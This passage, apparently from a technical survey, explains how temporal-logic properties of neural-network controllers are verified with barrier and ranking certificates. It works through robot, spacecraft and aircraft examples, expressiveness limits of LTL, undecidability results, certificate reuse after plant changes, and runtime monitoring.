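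The successor also replaces gradient descent with a constraint solver. Its network multiplies two parts. One part is a set of linear functions of the registers, and the other consists of neurons that switch each linear function on or off. Training means solving for the weights, and products of unknowns appear again, because a neuron's output and the weight that multiplies it are both unknown. But each hidden neuron outputs only 1 or −1, so the product z is either w or −w. Four linear inequalities can express this with a binary variable u and a known bound P on the weights:

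- z − w ≤ 2P(1 − u) and z − w ≥ −2P(1 − u);
- z + w ≤ 2Pu and z + w ≥ −2Pu.

The first line forces z = w when u = 1, and the second forces z = −w when u = 0. The whole training problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which the optimiser Gurobi can solve with no coefficients fixed in advance.

The loop starts with no data and learns only from counterexamples. It first tries a linear function for each automaton state and adds neurons when no solution exists. Using linear functions alone, it completed 48% of the tasks, compared with 87% for the full method. Starting from random samples, as the 2024 method does, did not help.

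The benchmark has 634 tasks from eleven designs, again with five hours for each. The comparison adds rIC3, another academic model checker:

| Specification | Tasks | 2025 method | 2024 method | nuXmv | rIC3 | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 206 | 190 | – | 206 | 196 | 206 |
| Liveness only | 219 | 192 | 172 | 180 | 110 | 78 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | – | 154 | 129 | 96 |

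The 2025 method's advantage over nuXmv was more in speed than in coverage, as it completed 554 of the 634 tasks and nuXmv completed 540. With less than 7 seconds per task, it completed as many liveness tasks as nuXmv did in five hours. On combined tasks, it was at least 100 times faster than the best other tool in 43% of cases and was the only tool to finish 18% of them. It completed only 4 of 20 safety tasks on one design and none of 16 liveness tasks on another. Some of the failures came from Gurobi rather than the certificates, since the method completed 96% of tasks with Z3 as the learning engine, though it ran about seven times slower on average.

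These results also weaken the 2024 comparison. On the 194 liveness tasks that both papers used, nuXmv completed 117 in the 2024 experiments and 172 in the later ones, matching the 2024 neural method's total. The later experiments used a newer version of nuXmv and a larger machine, and these differences may explain much of the original gap.

For neural controllers, these results are mainly relevant to the certificate. On textbook-level designs, small networks often worked as certificates where linear functions failed, and exact solvers could check them. The check was easy partly because it used exact integer arithmetic and had only finitely many possible counterexamples to consider, and neither is true for a plant with real-valued states.

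### A spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal and colleagues (2024) check a neural-network spacecraft controller, trained with reinforcement learning, as a case study. The certificate is a second neural network, and a dedicated network verifier checks the controller and certificate together in discrete time.

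The specification is again a reach-avoid task, written ¬u U g in LTL, where g marks the goal region and u marks the unsafe states. A certificate for it is both a barrier and a ranking function. As a barrier, its value separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and as a ranking function, its value falls at each step outside the goal.

A single certificate for a large region is hard to train and harder to verify, so Mandal and colleagues compose a finite chain of simpler ones that covers the whole task. Each certificate covers one stage and proves that the spacecraft reaches a region where the next certificate applies. Mandal and colleagues also introduce a filtering technique that makes each certificate easier to produce.

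As with other reach-avoid tasks, the proof covers behavior only until the system reaches the goal, so it establishes neither recurrence nor persistence. Extending it to recurrence would also require showing that every successor of a goal state lies in the region the certificates cover. This adds only one single-step condition, but the controller may not satisfy it, because the original task does not reward a good position after arrival.

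### When the controller has to change

So far the controller has been fixed, and a counterexample could change only the certificate. But some controllers have no valid certificate. For example, if the charger's controller always outputs u = 0, a robot at x = 0.5 stays there, and training B further will not help.

In other cases, we can change either the certificate or the controller. Let the controller be u = −c·ReLU(x) with c = 0.2, so that x′ = 0.8x, and let B(x, q1) = x. At x = 0.1, B falls by only 0.02, less than the required η = 0.05. We can repair this by changing the certificate to B(x, q1) = 2.5x and raising its value in q0 from 1 to 2, or by raising c to 0.5.

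Edwards and colleagues let the learner change the controller and the certificate at the same time. Both are templates with separate weights, and the loss for the decrease condition contains the closed-loop dynamics, so a counterexample gives gradients for both sets of weights. The solver then checks the new pair, with the controller's formula substituted into the plant dynamics. They avoid certificates that only require a suitable input to exist at each state, because the solver would have to handle "for every state there is an input" in one query, which scales poorly.

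Edwards and colleagues found that training the controller with only the certificate term in the loss worked poorly, so they added a second term that rewards the controller for directing the system's motion towards the origin. On six control problems with ten runs each, this raised the success rate from 80% to 96.67% and cut the average time from 10.64 to 7.14 seconds.

They tested Fossil 2.0 on 26 benchmarks with two, three or eight state variables, all in continuous time. The properties combine reaching a region, avoiding one and remaining in one. The strongest of them, reach-avoid-remain, corresponds to ¬u U (g ∧ G h), where h is a region around the goal, and so includes a form of persistence. Specifications with several targets in sequence are outside the framework. These are some of the harder problems with a controller to find:

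| Property | State variables | Inputs | Successful runs | Average time (seconds) | Of which learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | 1 | 90% | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| Reach while avoid | 3 | 1 | 80% | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Converge while avoid | 3 | 1 | 90% | 19.8 | 2.7 |
| Reach, avoid, remain | 2 | 2 | 100% | 27.0 | 9.9 |
| Converge from a given region | 3 | 3 | 100% | 39.1 | 0.03 |

The safety problem in the first row used a nonlinear controller with tanh neurons. All the other problems used linear controllers, so the experiments provide little evidence about large neural controllers. The last column shows that the solver took most of the time in every row.

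*Control Closure Certificates* covers all omega-regular properties and has no separate controller template. Murali and colleagues write f(x, u) for the successor under input u and look for a function T such that:

1. for every state x, some input u gives T(x, f(x, u)) ≥ 0;
2. for every x, y and u, if T(x, f(x, u)) ≥ 0 and T(f(x, u), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.

Ranking conditions like the one above complete the certificate. The controller may then apply any input u with T(x, f(x, u)) ≥ 0. If the search fails, we repeat it with polynomials of higher degree, which changes T and therefore the set of permitted inputs.

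The first condition requires T(x, f(x, u)) to be nonnegative for some input u, which a sum-of-squares constraint cannot express directly. Murali and colleagues instead consider finitely many inputs uᵢ and require a weighted sum of the values T(x, f(x, uᵢ)), with positive weights, to be nonnegative. This guarantees that at least one value is nonnegative, but it is stricter than the original condition. For example, if two inputs have equal weights and values 1 and −3, the first input satisfies the original condition, but the sum is negative.

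The case study is an oscillator with two state variables. A parity automaton represents the property FG a. It numbers its states and accepts a run if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. The search found cubic certificates for finite visits, infinite visits and both together, but the computer ran out of memory above degree 4.

The oscillator is an easy test because it leaves the outer region for good without any control. With the input fixed at 0, its distance from the origin shrinks at every step until it is close to 0.22. The study of FG a restricts the second variable to values from 0 to 0.75, but from the state (−0.75, 0) every input moves that variable to −0.075. The theory assumes that successors stay inside the state space, so the certificate covers only runs that stay inside it.

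## Which properties the method can and cannot express

A certificate proves only what the automaton in the product encodes. In principle, any requirement that some NBA recognises is within reach, and many requirements on controllers need only a few automaton states:

| Requirement | Formula | States | What the certificate must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid d | G ¬d | 2 | no run reaches the accepting state |
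| Reach g and stay there | FG g | 2 | the loop is outside g only finitely often |
| Patrol a and b | GF a ∧ GF b | 3 | no run goes forever without a, or forever without b |
| Respond to r with s | G(r → F s) | 2 | no request waits forever |
| Visit a, then b | F(a ∧ F b) | 2 | every run completes both visits |
| Respond within k steps | G(r → (s ∨ X s ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ s)) | k + 2 | no run reaches the accepting state |

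The third column gives the number of states in a small NBA for the negated formula. In the first and last rows, a run enters the accepting state after the violation and can then stay there forever. The certificate must therefore rule out even the first visit, as a barrier certificate does.

Joining requirements with "and" increases the automaton's size only additively. The negation of φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is ¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂, so its automaton can be the union of the automata for ¬φ₁ and ¬φ₂. One can also verify φ₁ and φ₂ separately. Assumptions can require a larger automaton, because the negation of φ₁ → φ₂ is φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂. A single automaton then has to track both parts, and in the worst case their sizes roughly multiply.

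### An ordered visit, with the automaton as memory

Suppose a robot circles a ring of eight docks, numbered 0 to 7, and its controller always moves it to the next dock. It may start at any dock. It must collect a parcel at dock 2, labelled a, and then deliver it to dock 6, labelled b. The LTL formula for this task is F(a ∧ F b).

The NBA for the negation has two states, "empty" and "carrying", both accepting. It starts in "empty" and moves to "carrying" when it reads a. In "carrying" it loops on every letter without b and has no move on letters with b, so the run stops when the robot delivers the parcel.

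Since both states are accepting, a co-Büchi ranking function B has to fall at every step. The number of steps left until delivery does this with η = 1. From dock 4, the product run is:

| Dock | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton state | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty | carrying | carrying | carrying | carrying |
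| B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reaches dock 6 twice, but only the second visit counts. B is 8 on the first visit and 0 on the second. A function of the dock alone could not work, because it would have to decrease at each of the eight steps of a lap yet have the same value at the start and end.

This memory is part of the proof, and the controller cannot use it. On a straight track, a robot might have to move right to collect the parcel and then left through the same positions to deliver it. A feed-forward controller whose only input is the position returns the same action on both passes, so it cannot do the task. It needs an extra input, such as a sensor for the parcel, and that input becomes part of the state x.

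### Every even step

Omega-regular properties include some that LTL cannot express. The standard example is "a holds at every even step", with nothing required at odd steps. An automaton for this property needs two states, both accepting. The initial state, "even", has transitions only on letters that contain a, while "odd" has transitions on every letter. Each transition leads to the other state.

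Wolper (1983) proved in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* that no LTL formula expresses the property "a holds at every even step", counting from 0. For example, a ∧ G(a → XX a) is too strong, because if a also holds at one odd step, the formula requires it at every later odd step.

The proof uses traces in which a holds for the first i steps, fails once and then holds forever. Counting from step 0, a fails at step i, so the trace has the property if i is odd and violates it if i is even. Wolper shows that a formula with n X operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i > n. It therefore cannot distinguish i = n + 1 from i = n + 2, although only one of those traces has the property.

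The proof is by induction on the formula. A proposition depends only on the first letter, which is the same on all these traces. The formula X ψ has the same truth value on the trace with i leading a's as ψ has on the trace with i − 1, and ψ contains one fewer X, so the claim for ψ applies. G and U also depend on later suffixes, but their subformulas have the same value on every suffix with more than n leading a's, so adding another leading a does not change the formula's value.

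LTL cannot count modulo a number. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) calls a property counter-free if, once a block in a word has been repeated often enough, further repetitions never change whether the word has the property. LTL expresses exactly the omega-regular properties that meet this condition and a similar one for blocks inside an endlessly repeated part. It cannot express the even-step property because each extra a before the gap changes whether the word has that property. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) summarises a theorem by Diekert and Gastin that LTL can express a property exactly when a counter-free Büchi automaton accepts it.

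Certificates work for either class, because the product can be built with any NBA. Take the overshooting loop x' = −x/2 from the first section, with starting states in [1, 2], and let the proposition a stand for x ≥ 0. The trajectory alternates between positive and negative values, so a holds at every even step. The NBA for the negation of this property has the states "even" and "odd" and an accepting state "missed", which it enters if a fails at an even step. The functions −x for "even", x for "odd" and the constant 1 for "missed" form a barrier certificate. In "even", a value of at most 0 means x ≥ 0, so a holds and the run moves to "odd" with value −x/2 ≤ 0. In "odd", a value of at most 0 means x ≤ 0, and the run returns to "even" with value x/2 ≤ 0.

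Engineers who want to keep using LTL can extend the modelled state with a bit that flips at every step. If e labels the even steps, G(e → a) expresses the property that a holds at every even step.

### Comparing two trajectories

A requirement such as "trajectories that start close together stay close together" compares trajectories, so no set of permitted traces can express it. The simpler requirement that all traces of a loop agree shows why. A loop whose only trace has the proposition a holding at every step satisfies this requirement, and so does a loop whose only trace has a holding at no step. If a set of permitted traces expressed the requirement, it would contain both traces, and a loop with both would satisfy the requirement even though its traces disagree.

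Requirements of this kind are called hyperproperties. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses many of them by putting the quantifiers "for all traces" or "for some trace" in front of a formula that refers to several traces at once. *Visualizing Game-Based Certificates for Hyperproperty Verification* (2025) notes that known LTL techniques still apply if a formula uses only one kind of quantifier. To apply them, one runs copies of the system side by side and treats them as one system.

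Suppose two robots both follow the halving loop x' = 0.5x, one starting at x and the other at y, within 0.1 of each other. The function B(x, y) = (x − y)² − 0.01 can prove that they always stay within 0.1. It is at most 0 at the start and positive whenever the distance exceeds 0.1. Since each step halves the distance, B is an ordinary barrier certificate for the doubled system, which contains both robots. The doubled system has twice as many variables, so a loop with six state variables becomes one with 12, and a closure certificate over pairs of the doubled system's states has 24.

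Properties that mix universal and existential quantifiers over traces are harder to verify. Opacity, a security property, requires that an observer can never tell whether the system started in a secret state. For every trace from a secret state, some trace from a non-secret state must look the same to the observer, so a proof must include a way to choose the second trace.

*Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a game for systems with inputs. Its barrier condition must hold for every input to the "for all" copies, but only for some input to the "for some" copies. The method uses this condition to block automaton moves, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues did for LTL. The paper verifies one case study on opacity and one on robustness to the initial state. Like the method of Wongpiromsarn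 and colleagues, this one cannot verify a correct system that visits accepting states. Murali and colleagues list more general hyperproperties as future work for control closure certificates.

### Claims about what is possible

"The robot can always get back to its charger" is a claim about branching. It allows trajectories that never reach the charger, as long as every reachable state has some continuation that does. In a deterministic closed loop, each state has only one continuation, so the claim reduces to GF c, where c marks the charger. The claim and GF c can differ when a state has several possible successors, depending on a disturbance or a human operator.

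Two small systems show that traces do not determine whether the robot can always still reach the charger. In the first, the robot can wait in a hallway indefinitely, or move to the charger at any step and stay there. The second is the same except that the robot can also move from the hallway into a locked room, where it remains forever. The hallway and the room have the same label, so both systems have the same traces, in which c (the robot is at the charger) either never holds or holds forever from some later step on. But the robot can reach the charger from every state of the first system, while in the second it cannot reach the charger from the locked room.

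Proving such a claim requires a different rule. One could use an invariant that every transition preserves and a nonnegative function that, outside the charger, decreases by a fixed amount for at least one successor. The second condition is existential, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates for a single run, but it must hold throughout the invariant.

### Counting without a bound

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an unbounded count. *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (Liu, 2016) gives an example of a property this rules out, "p occurs periodically", where the period is fixed but can be any number.

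No Büchi automaton can recognise the property that p holds periodically, where the period may be any length. Suppose an automaton with n states did. It would accept a trace that forever repeats one step where p holds followed by m steps where p fails, for some m greater than n. During each gap, the accepting run must visit some state twice. Repeating the part of the run between those two visits lengthens the gap and removes no accepting visit. If we make each gap longer than the last in this way, the automaton still accepts the resulting trace. But the gaps in that trace grow without limit, so p is not periodic, which contradicts the assumption that the automaton recognises the property.

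By the same argument, "the time between charges never exceeds some bound" is not omega-regular when the specification does not name the bound. It is omega-regular for a given bound k. Allowing formulas to quantify over the number of steps would avoid the problem, but Liu shows that satisfiability then becomes undecidable because the formulas can encode arithmetic.

A certificate sometimes proves more than the formula states. For example, a bounded Büchi ranking function for GF a also limits the wait for the next a, as in the charger example.

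Counters can also be part of the plant. A finite automaton that reads only collections and deliveries cannot check "Never deliver more parcels than you have collected". If the plant's state includes n, the number of parcels collected minus the number delivered, the requirement becomes G ¬(n < 0), and the certificate treats n like any other state variable.

### Seconds and steps

The formulas measure time in steps, so the number of steps in a deadline depends on the sampling interval. With a sample every 0.1 seconds, "within two seconds" means k = 20, and the automaton for a response has 22 states. With a sample every 0.01 seconds, it has 202. Alternatively, the system state can include a timer for how long the oldest request has waited. The automaton then needs only two states to express that the timer never exceeds two seconds, but the certificate has an extra variable.

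The automaton reads the system's state only at sample times, so it can miss a violation that occurs between samples. A robot that moves at one metre per second and is sampled every 0.1 seconds travels 10 centimetres between samples, so it can hit an obstacle 5 centimetres wide without any sample falling inside the obstacle. If d means that the robot is in an obstacle, the sampled trace then satisfies G ¬d even though the robot has crashed.

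If the speed never exceeds one metre per second, every point on the path lies within 5 centimetres of a sampled position. Enlarging the danger zone by 5 centimetres on every side therefore restores the guarantee. A region the robot must stay inside has to shrink by the same margin. Recurrence needs no correction, since a sample inside the charging area is a real visit.

### Degrees of satisfaction

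An LTL formula is either true or false on a trace, so it does not distinguish a robot that misses an obstacle by a metre from one that misses it by a millimetre. Signal temporal logic (STL) makes this distinction. It gives each formula a number, its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it violates it. (Probability thresholds for stochastic loops measure how often a formula holds, which is a different question.)

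For a condition μ(x) ≥ 0, the robustness is the value of μ(x) at the current step. "And" takes the minimum of two robustness values, and "or" takes the maximum. G over a time window takes the minimum over its steps, and F takes the maximum. In the halving loop, the robustness of "x falls below 0.1 within four steps" is the largest value of 0.1 − x over steps 0 to 4, which is 0.1 − x₀/16. This is 0.0375 for x₀ = 1 and higher for any smaller x₀.

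Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, turn this calculation into a neural network. The key is that ReLU neurons can compute a minimum exactly:

min(x, y) = ½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

A similar formula gives the maximum. The construction has three steps:

1. If the plant model is also a ReLU network or linear, compose it with the controller K times to get a network that maps the initial state to the whole trajectory of K steps.
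2. Add a network of minimum and maximum operations that follows the structure of the formula. Its weights come directly from the formula, so this part needs no training.
3. Use a network verifier to bound the output over all initial states. If the lower bound is positive, every trajectory satisfies the formula.

The verifier can compute the output range exactly or overestimate it to save time. These are some of the results:

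| Requirement | Steps | Analysis | Robustness | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region, avoid two others | 100 | exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | verified | 1,167 |
| The same | 100 | approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | inconclusive | 35 |
| Restore a safe distance within 3 steps | 53 | exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | verified | 260 |
| The same | 53 | approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | verified | 24 |
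| Visit 2 regions in order | 32 | exact | 0.1033 to 0.2000 | verified | 78 |
| Visit 3 regions in order | 35 | exact | 0.1033 to 0.1735 | verified | 1,955 |
| Visit 4 regions in order | 35 | exact | 0.1032 to 0.1462 | verified | 2,369 |
| The same, with the last time window one step later | 36 | exact | −0.3271 to 0.1040 | refuted | 1,023 |

The approximate analysis was about 11 times faster on the distance problem, where the margin was large, but it could not settle the first problem, where the margin was tiny.

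The method needs no certificate, so no search for one can fail, but it works only for a fixed number of steps. The network for the first requirement has 900 layers for the trajectory alone, and GF a would need infinitely many. A ranking function covers the infinite run with one inequality per step, and its size does not depend on the length of the run. Hashemi and colleagues trained the nonlinear plant models on simulated data, so their proofs for these plants apply to the learned models and not to the original equations. Like the LTL methods, theirs covers only the sampled times, and they leave the behaviour in between to standard error analysis.

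### Labels and cameras

Every proposition must be a function of the modelled state. If the model has no variable for pedestrians, no label can mean "a pedestrian is near", so the method cannot verify a requirement about them. The state must also determine the controller's action. If the controller stores earlier inputs, the state x must include that memory, and if it reads sensors, the model must describe what they return. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out that many real systems provide measurements from only a few sensors.

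This is difficult when the controller's input is a camera image. Suppose an aircraft's controller π takes an image and returns a steering command. The specification concerns altitude and distance to the runway, which are part of the state x, but π does not receive x. To define the closed loop, we need a function C that maps each state to the image the camera would take there. The loop is then x' = g(x, π(C(x))).

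Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) build such a function for runway landing in *NNLander-VeriF*. They model an ideal pinhole camera whose black-and-white image shows the runway's two edges as lines. Perspective involves division, which a ReLU network cannot compute exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state by the four image coordinates of a runway line's endpoints, plus a fifth number, the difference between two products of these coordinates. In the new coordinates, ReLU neurons can test whether the line crosses a given pixel.

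The camera network feeds into the controller, and together they form one ReLU network from state to action. This combined network could replace π in any of the certificate conditions, but it is large. The camera part needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 per line for a 16 × 16 pixel image. The controller has two layers of 128 neurons.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry use a finite abstraction instead of certificates. They divide the state space into 16³ = 4,096 cells and compute how far the controller's action may vary within a cell without violating the specification. A network verifier then checks each cell, which took 76 seconds on average. At that rate, checking all 4,096 cells one after another would take about three and a half days. They report times for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500.

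Santa Cruz and Shoukry's experiment checked a safety property over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or two seconds of flight. They list two limitations: their camera model has no image noise, and more pixels require extra computation. Because the model omits noise, a proof based on it does not cover a smudged lens or a runway in fog.

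## What a successful or failed search establishes

If a search returns a certificate that a sound checker accepts, the formula holds on every trajectory of the modelled closed loop. If it finds a trajectory that violates the formula, the controller does not meet its specification. A search that runs out of time, memory or templates before finding either is inconclusive. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a neural certificate search that exceeds its time limit.

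### Inconclusive searches

An inconclusive search does not tell us whether the controller is correct, as two versions of the charger example show. In both, the robot starts in [0, 1] and must satisfy GF a, where a means x < 0.1. The first version is the modified loop with the unreachable stuck state at x = 3, which satisfies GF a. In the second, the controller always outputs 0, so a robot that starts at 0.5 violates GF a. A search for a polynomial co-Büchi ranking function fails on both loops at every degree.

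A search can fail for several reasons:

- The template is too small or of the wrong kind. On the modified loop, an invariant and a separate ranking function succeed where a single polynomial fails.
- The learner misses a certificate that the template contains. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, as it did on all ten designs of a video controller in the hardware experiments.
- The formula holds, but no certificate of the chosen kind exists. The two-counter program with ever longer gaps has no co-Büchi ranking function of any form.
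- The formula is false.

A counterexample from the verifier refutes only the candidate certificate, and the system may still satisfy the specification. In the learn-and-check run on the halving loop, the verifier returned x = 0.1 because the candidate decreased too little there, but a robot that starts at 0.1 still satisfies GF a.

Refuting the controller requires a violating trajectory. For a safety property, a finite simulation that enters the danger zone is enough if its arithmetic is exact or its rounding errors are bounded. No finite simulation can refute GF a, but a region that traps the robot away from its charger can. For example, if the closed loop is x' = 0.5x + 0.25, every state in [0.4, 0.6] moves into [0.45, 0.55], so a robot that starts in [0.4, 0.6] never comes within 0.1 of the charger.

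### Why no algorithm settles every case

A better search settles more cases, but no algorithm can settle all of them. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) study whether a plant with a ReLU controller has a trajectory from a set of initial states to a set of target states, where both sets are described by linear inequalities.

They prove that the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in finite time in every case. It remains undecidable even when the plant simply takes the controller's output as its next state, there is one initial state, and the network has whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. It is also undecidable for networks with a single hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs has no fixed limit.

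The proof turns a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer, into a closed loop. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold natural numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (leaving 0 unchanged), or jump to another line if the counter is 0. The last line is STOP. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches STOP.

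The loop's state is (p, c, d), where p is the current line and c and d are the counters. The network needs to detect which line is current. One way to do this for line ℓ is

on = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1),

which is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 at every other whole number. The instructions then become short formulas:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New line | New value of c |
|---|---|---|
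| add 1 to c | p + on | c + on |
| subtract 1 from c | p + on | ReLU(c − on) |
| jump to line m if c = 0 | p + on + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(on − c) | c |

In the jump, ReLU(on − c) is 1 only if line ℓ is current and c is 0. The network computes all the instructions in parallel, and only the one on the current line changes the state. At STOP, no instruction is active, so the state stays the same. The loop therefore reaches the last line exactly when the machine stops.

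For example, let line 0 add 1 to c, let line 1 jump to line 0 if d = 0, and let line 2 be STOP. The trajectory is (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on, and the machine never stops. If line 1 tests c instead of d, the trajectory is (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0), and the machine stops after two steps. It is easy to see whether these three-line programs stop, but no method can decide this for all programs.

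The same construction rules out a general algorithm for deciding recurrence (GF t) or persistence (FG t). If t marks the STOP line, then F t, GF t and FG t are all true or all false, because the loop stays at STOP once it arrives. An algorithm that decided any one of them for every closed loop would also decide whether any given machine stops.

The counters can grow without limit, whereas many certificate methods assume a bounded state space. The problem remains undecidable even with a bounded state space. Schilling and Zimmermann cite Siegelmann and Sontag's earlier undecidability result for networks whose activation function caps every neuron's output at 1.

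### What remains possible

Reachability becomes semi-decidable for a broad class of plants, which means that an algorithm will eventually confirm that the loop can reach the target if it can, but may run forever if it cannot. With one initial state and exact arithmetic, the algorithm can simulate the loop step by step. For an infinite set of initial states, it needs a way to follow infinitely many trajectories at once.

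Schilling and Zimmermann use Büchi automata that read numbers instead of traces. A real number in binary is an infinite word, so an automaton can read the digits of several numbers in parallel and accept only if the numbers satisfy a given relation. An earlier result shows that, for any ReLU network, some NBA recognises the relation between its inputs and outputs. If another NBA does the same for the plant, combining the two gives an automaton for k steps of the loop. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the algorithm restricts this automaton to the initial and target sets and checks whether it accepts any word. The method covers plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control.

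If the target is the danger zone, this algorithm eventually detects every unsafe loop. A search for certificates cannot do the same for every safe loop, because some safe loops have no polynomial barrier certificate of any degree. If they all had one, safety would be decidable for plants made of linear pieces, which it is not. For these plants, an algorithm can decide whether a certificate of a given degree exists, so it could try each degree in turn while the reachability algorithm ran alongside, and one of the two would always finish. The same argument applies to certificates that are ReLU networks of any size.

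This is compatible with the completeness theorems in earlier sections, which prove only that some function exists. For example, every safe loop has a barrier certificate that is 0 on the reachable states and 1 everywhere else, but writing it down requires knowing which states are reachable, which was the original question. Undecidability also means only that no algorithm works for every loop, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify.

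### What a proof assumes

A checked certificate proves a statement about a mathematical model. Whether the real robot behaves the same way depends on several assumptions, and small changes to the halving loop x' = 0.5x show how each can fail:

- **The plant model.** If the floor slopes and the robot rolls back by 0.06 at each step, the real loop is x' = 0.5x + 0.06. It settles at 0.12, outside the charging area.
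- **The disturbance set.** A proof can allow for any push w between 0 and 0.04. With B(x, q1) = x, the fall is 0.5x − w, which is at least 0.01 when x ≥ 0.1, so the ranking argument still works. It does not cover a push of 0.06.
- **Exact arithmetic.** Solvers usually treat states and weights as real numbers, but a robot computes with limited precision. If its motor accepts only multiples of 0.25, the command −0.1 at x = 0.2 becomes 0 and the robot stays where it is.
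- **The formula.** GF a allows the time between visits to grow forever. An engineer who wants a visit every hour has to write a different formula.
- **The labelling.** With a constant push of 0.04, the robot settles at 0.08 and satisfies GF a. If the charging cable reaches only 0.05, the robot never charges.

Data-driven proofs add assumptions of their own, such as a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples.

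### Keeping a guarantee after the plant changes

When the plant changes, the old certificate may no longer be valid, and training a new one takes a lot of computation. VeRecycle handles changes in the dynamics that are limited to a known region but have not yet been measured. It applies to noisy control loops that must complete a reach-avoid task with a required probability ρ.

As before, the certificate C is at most 1 at the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe states. Let m be the lowest value of C in the changed region. Lutz and colleagues prove that if m ≥ 1, the old certificate still guarantees the probability

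min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

The proof treats the changed region as if it were unsafe. Outside the region, the dynamics are the same as before, so C still falls on average there. C must climb to m for the system to enter the region, and the chance of that is therefore at most 1/m. This is the best guarantee that the old certificate can give for every possible change, because the system might get stuck in the region, and C would then stop falling.

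In one example, a robot moves from room 4 to room 5 of a warehouse with probability at least 0.88. After an unknown change in room 2, VeRecycle lowers the guarantee to 0.70 (m ≈ 3.33). The robot does not need to enter room 2, but the certificate alone cannot rule out a detour through it.

Lutz and colleagues tested nine such trips, each with seven possible changed rooms, and ran each of the 63 resulting tasks with five random seeds. Training and checking a certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average. VeRecycle cut this time by three orders of magnitude because it only has to find a lower bound on C in one room.

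They also planned whole routes from room 0 to room 8 by choosing the sequence of trips with the highest product of guarantees. When room 2 changed, the guarantee for the old route dropped to zero, but a route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 still had 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62 ≈ 0.34. These are the average guarantees over all seven changes:

| Method | Change next to the target room | Change elsewhere | All changes |
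|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Further training from the old certificates | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| New certificates from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

VeRecycle did worse next to the target because the certificates for both trips into that room had needlessly low values elsewhere. Further training could raise those values but would take much more computation.

The formula does not apply to recurrence. A reach-avoid task ends at its target, but a robot that patrols forever makes infinitely many trips, so if each trip carried the same fixed risk of entering the changed region, the robot would be certain to enter it eventually. For a noise-free loop with a co-Büchi ranking function B, a stricter check is whether B is negative throughout the changed region for every automaton state. If it is, the old proof remains valid, because its decrease conditions apply only where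 B ≥ 0.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

If a certificate is too hard to check over the whole state space, one can check it while the system runs, on only the states the system could soon reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for neural barrier certificates in continuous time. Its monitor uses the plant model and known limits on the control input to compute a region containing every state the system could reach within a chosen lookahead time. It then checks the certificate's conditions in that region, and a violation can trigger a backup controller. The monitor does not need access to the main controller.

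If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and must warn h seconds in advance, each check has to finish within ε seconds and cover the next h + 2ε seconds. The extra 2ε seconds allow for the computation and the wait for the next result.

To keep the checks fast, the monitor splits the state space into pieces, each with a fixed set of active ReLU neurons. The certificate is linear on each piece, so its conditions become simple inequalities. The monitor checks pieces only if the lookahead region touches the danger zone. It then finds a piece on the certificate's boundary and works outwards to its neighbours.

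The case study is a satellite that approaches another satellite, with six state variables and a control decision every 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues compared the monitor with a check of the full state space, using 323 runs from random initial states:

| Certificate network | Full check | Runs with a violation, looking 4 seconds ahead | Runs with a violation, looking 20 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
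| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. The published counts for the eight-layer network do not always add up to 323, so the figures for that network are less certain than the others.

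For the eight-layer network, the full check was inconclusive and the monitor showed that the certificate was invalid. The satellite could still have stayed in its safe region, because the violating states lie in an enclosure that may be larger than the set the satellite can reach, and another certificate might work. The monitor also depends on the plant model, and a warning may come too late if the satellite is close to the edge of the certified region.

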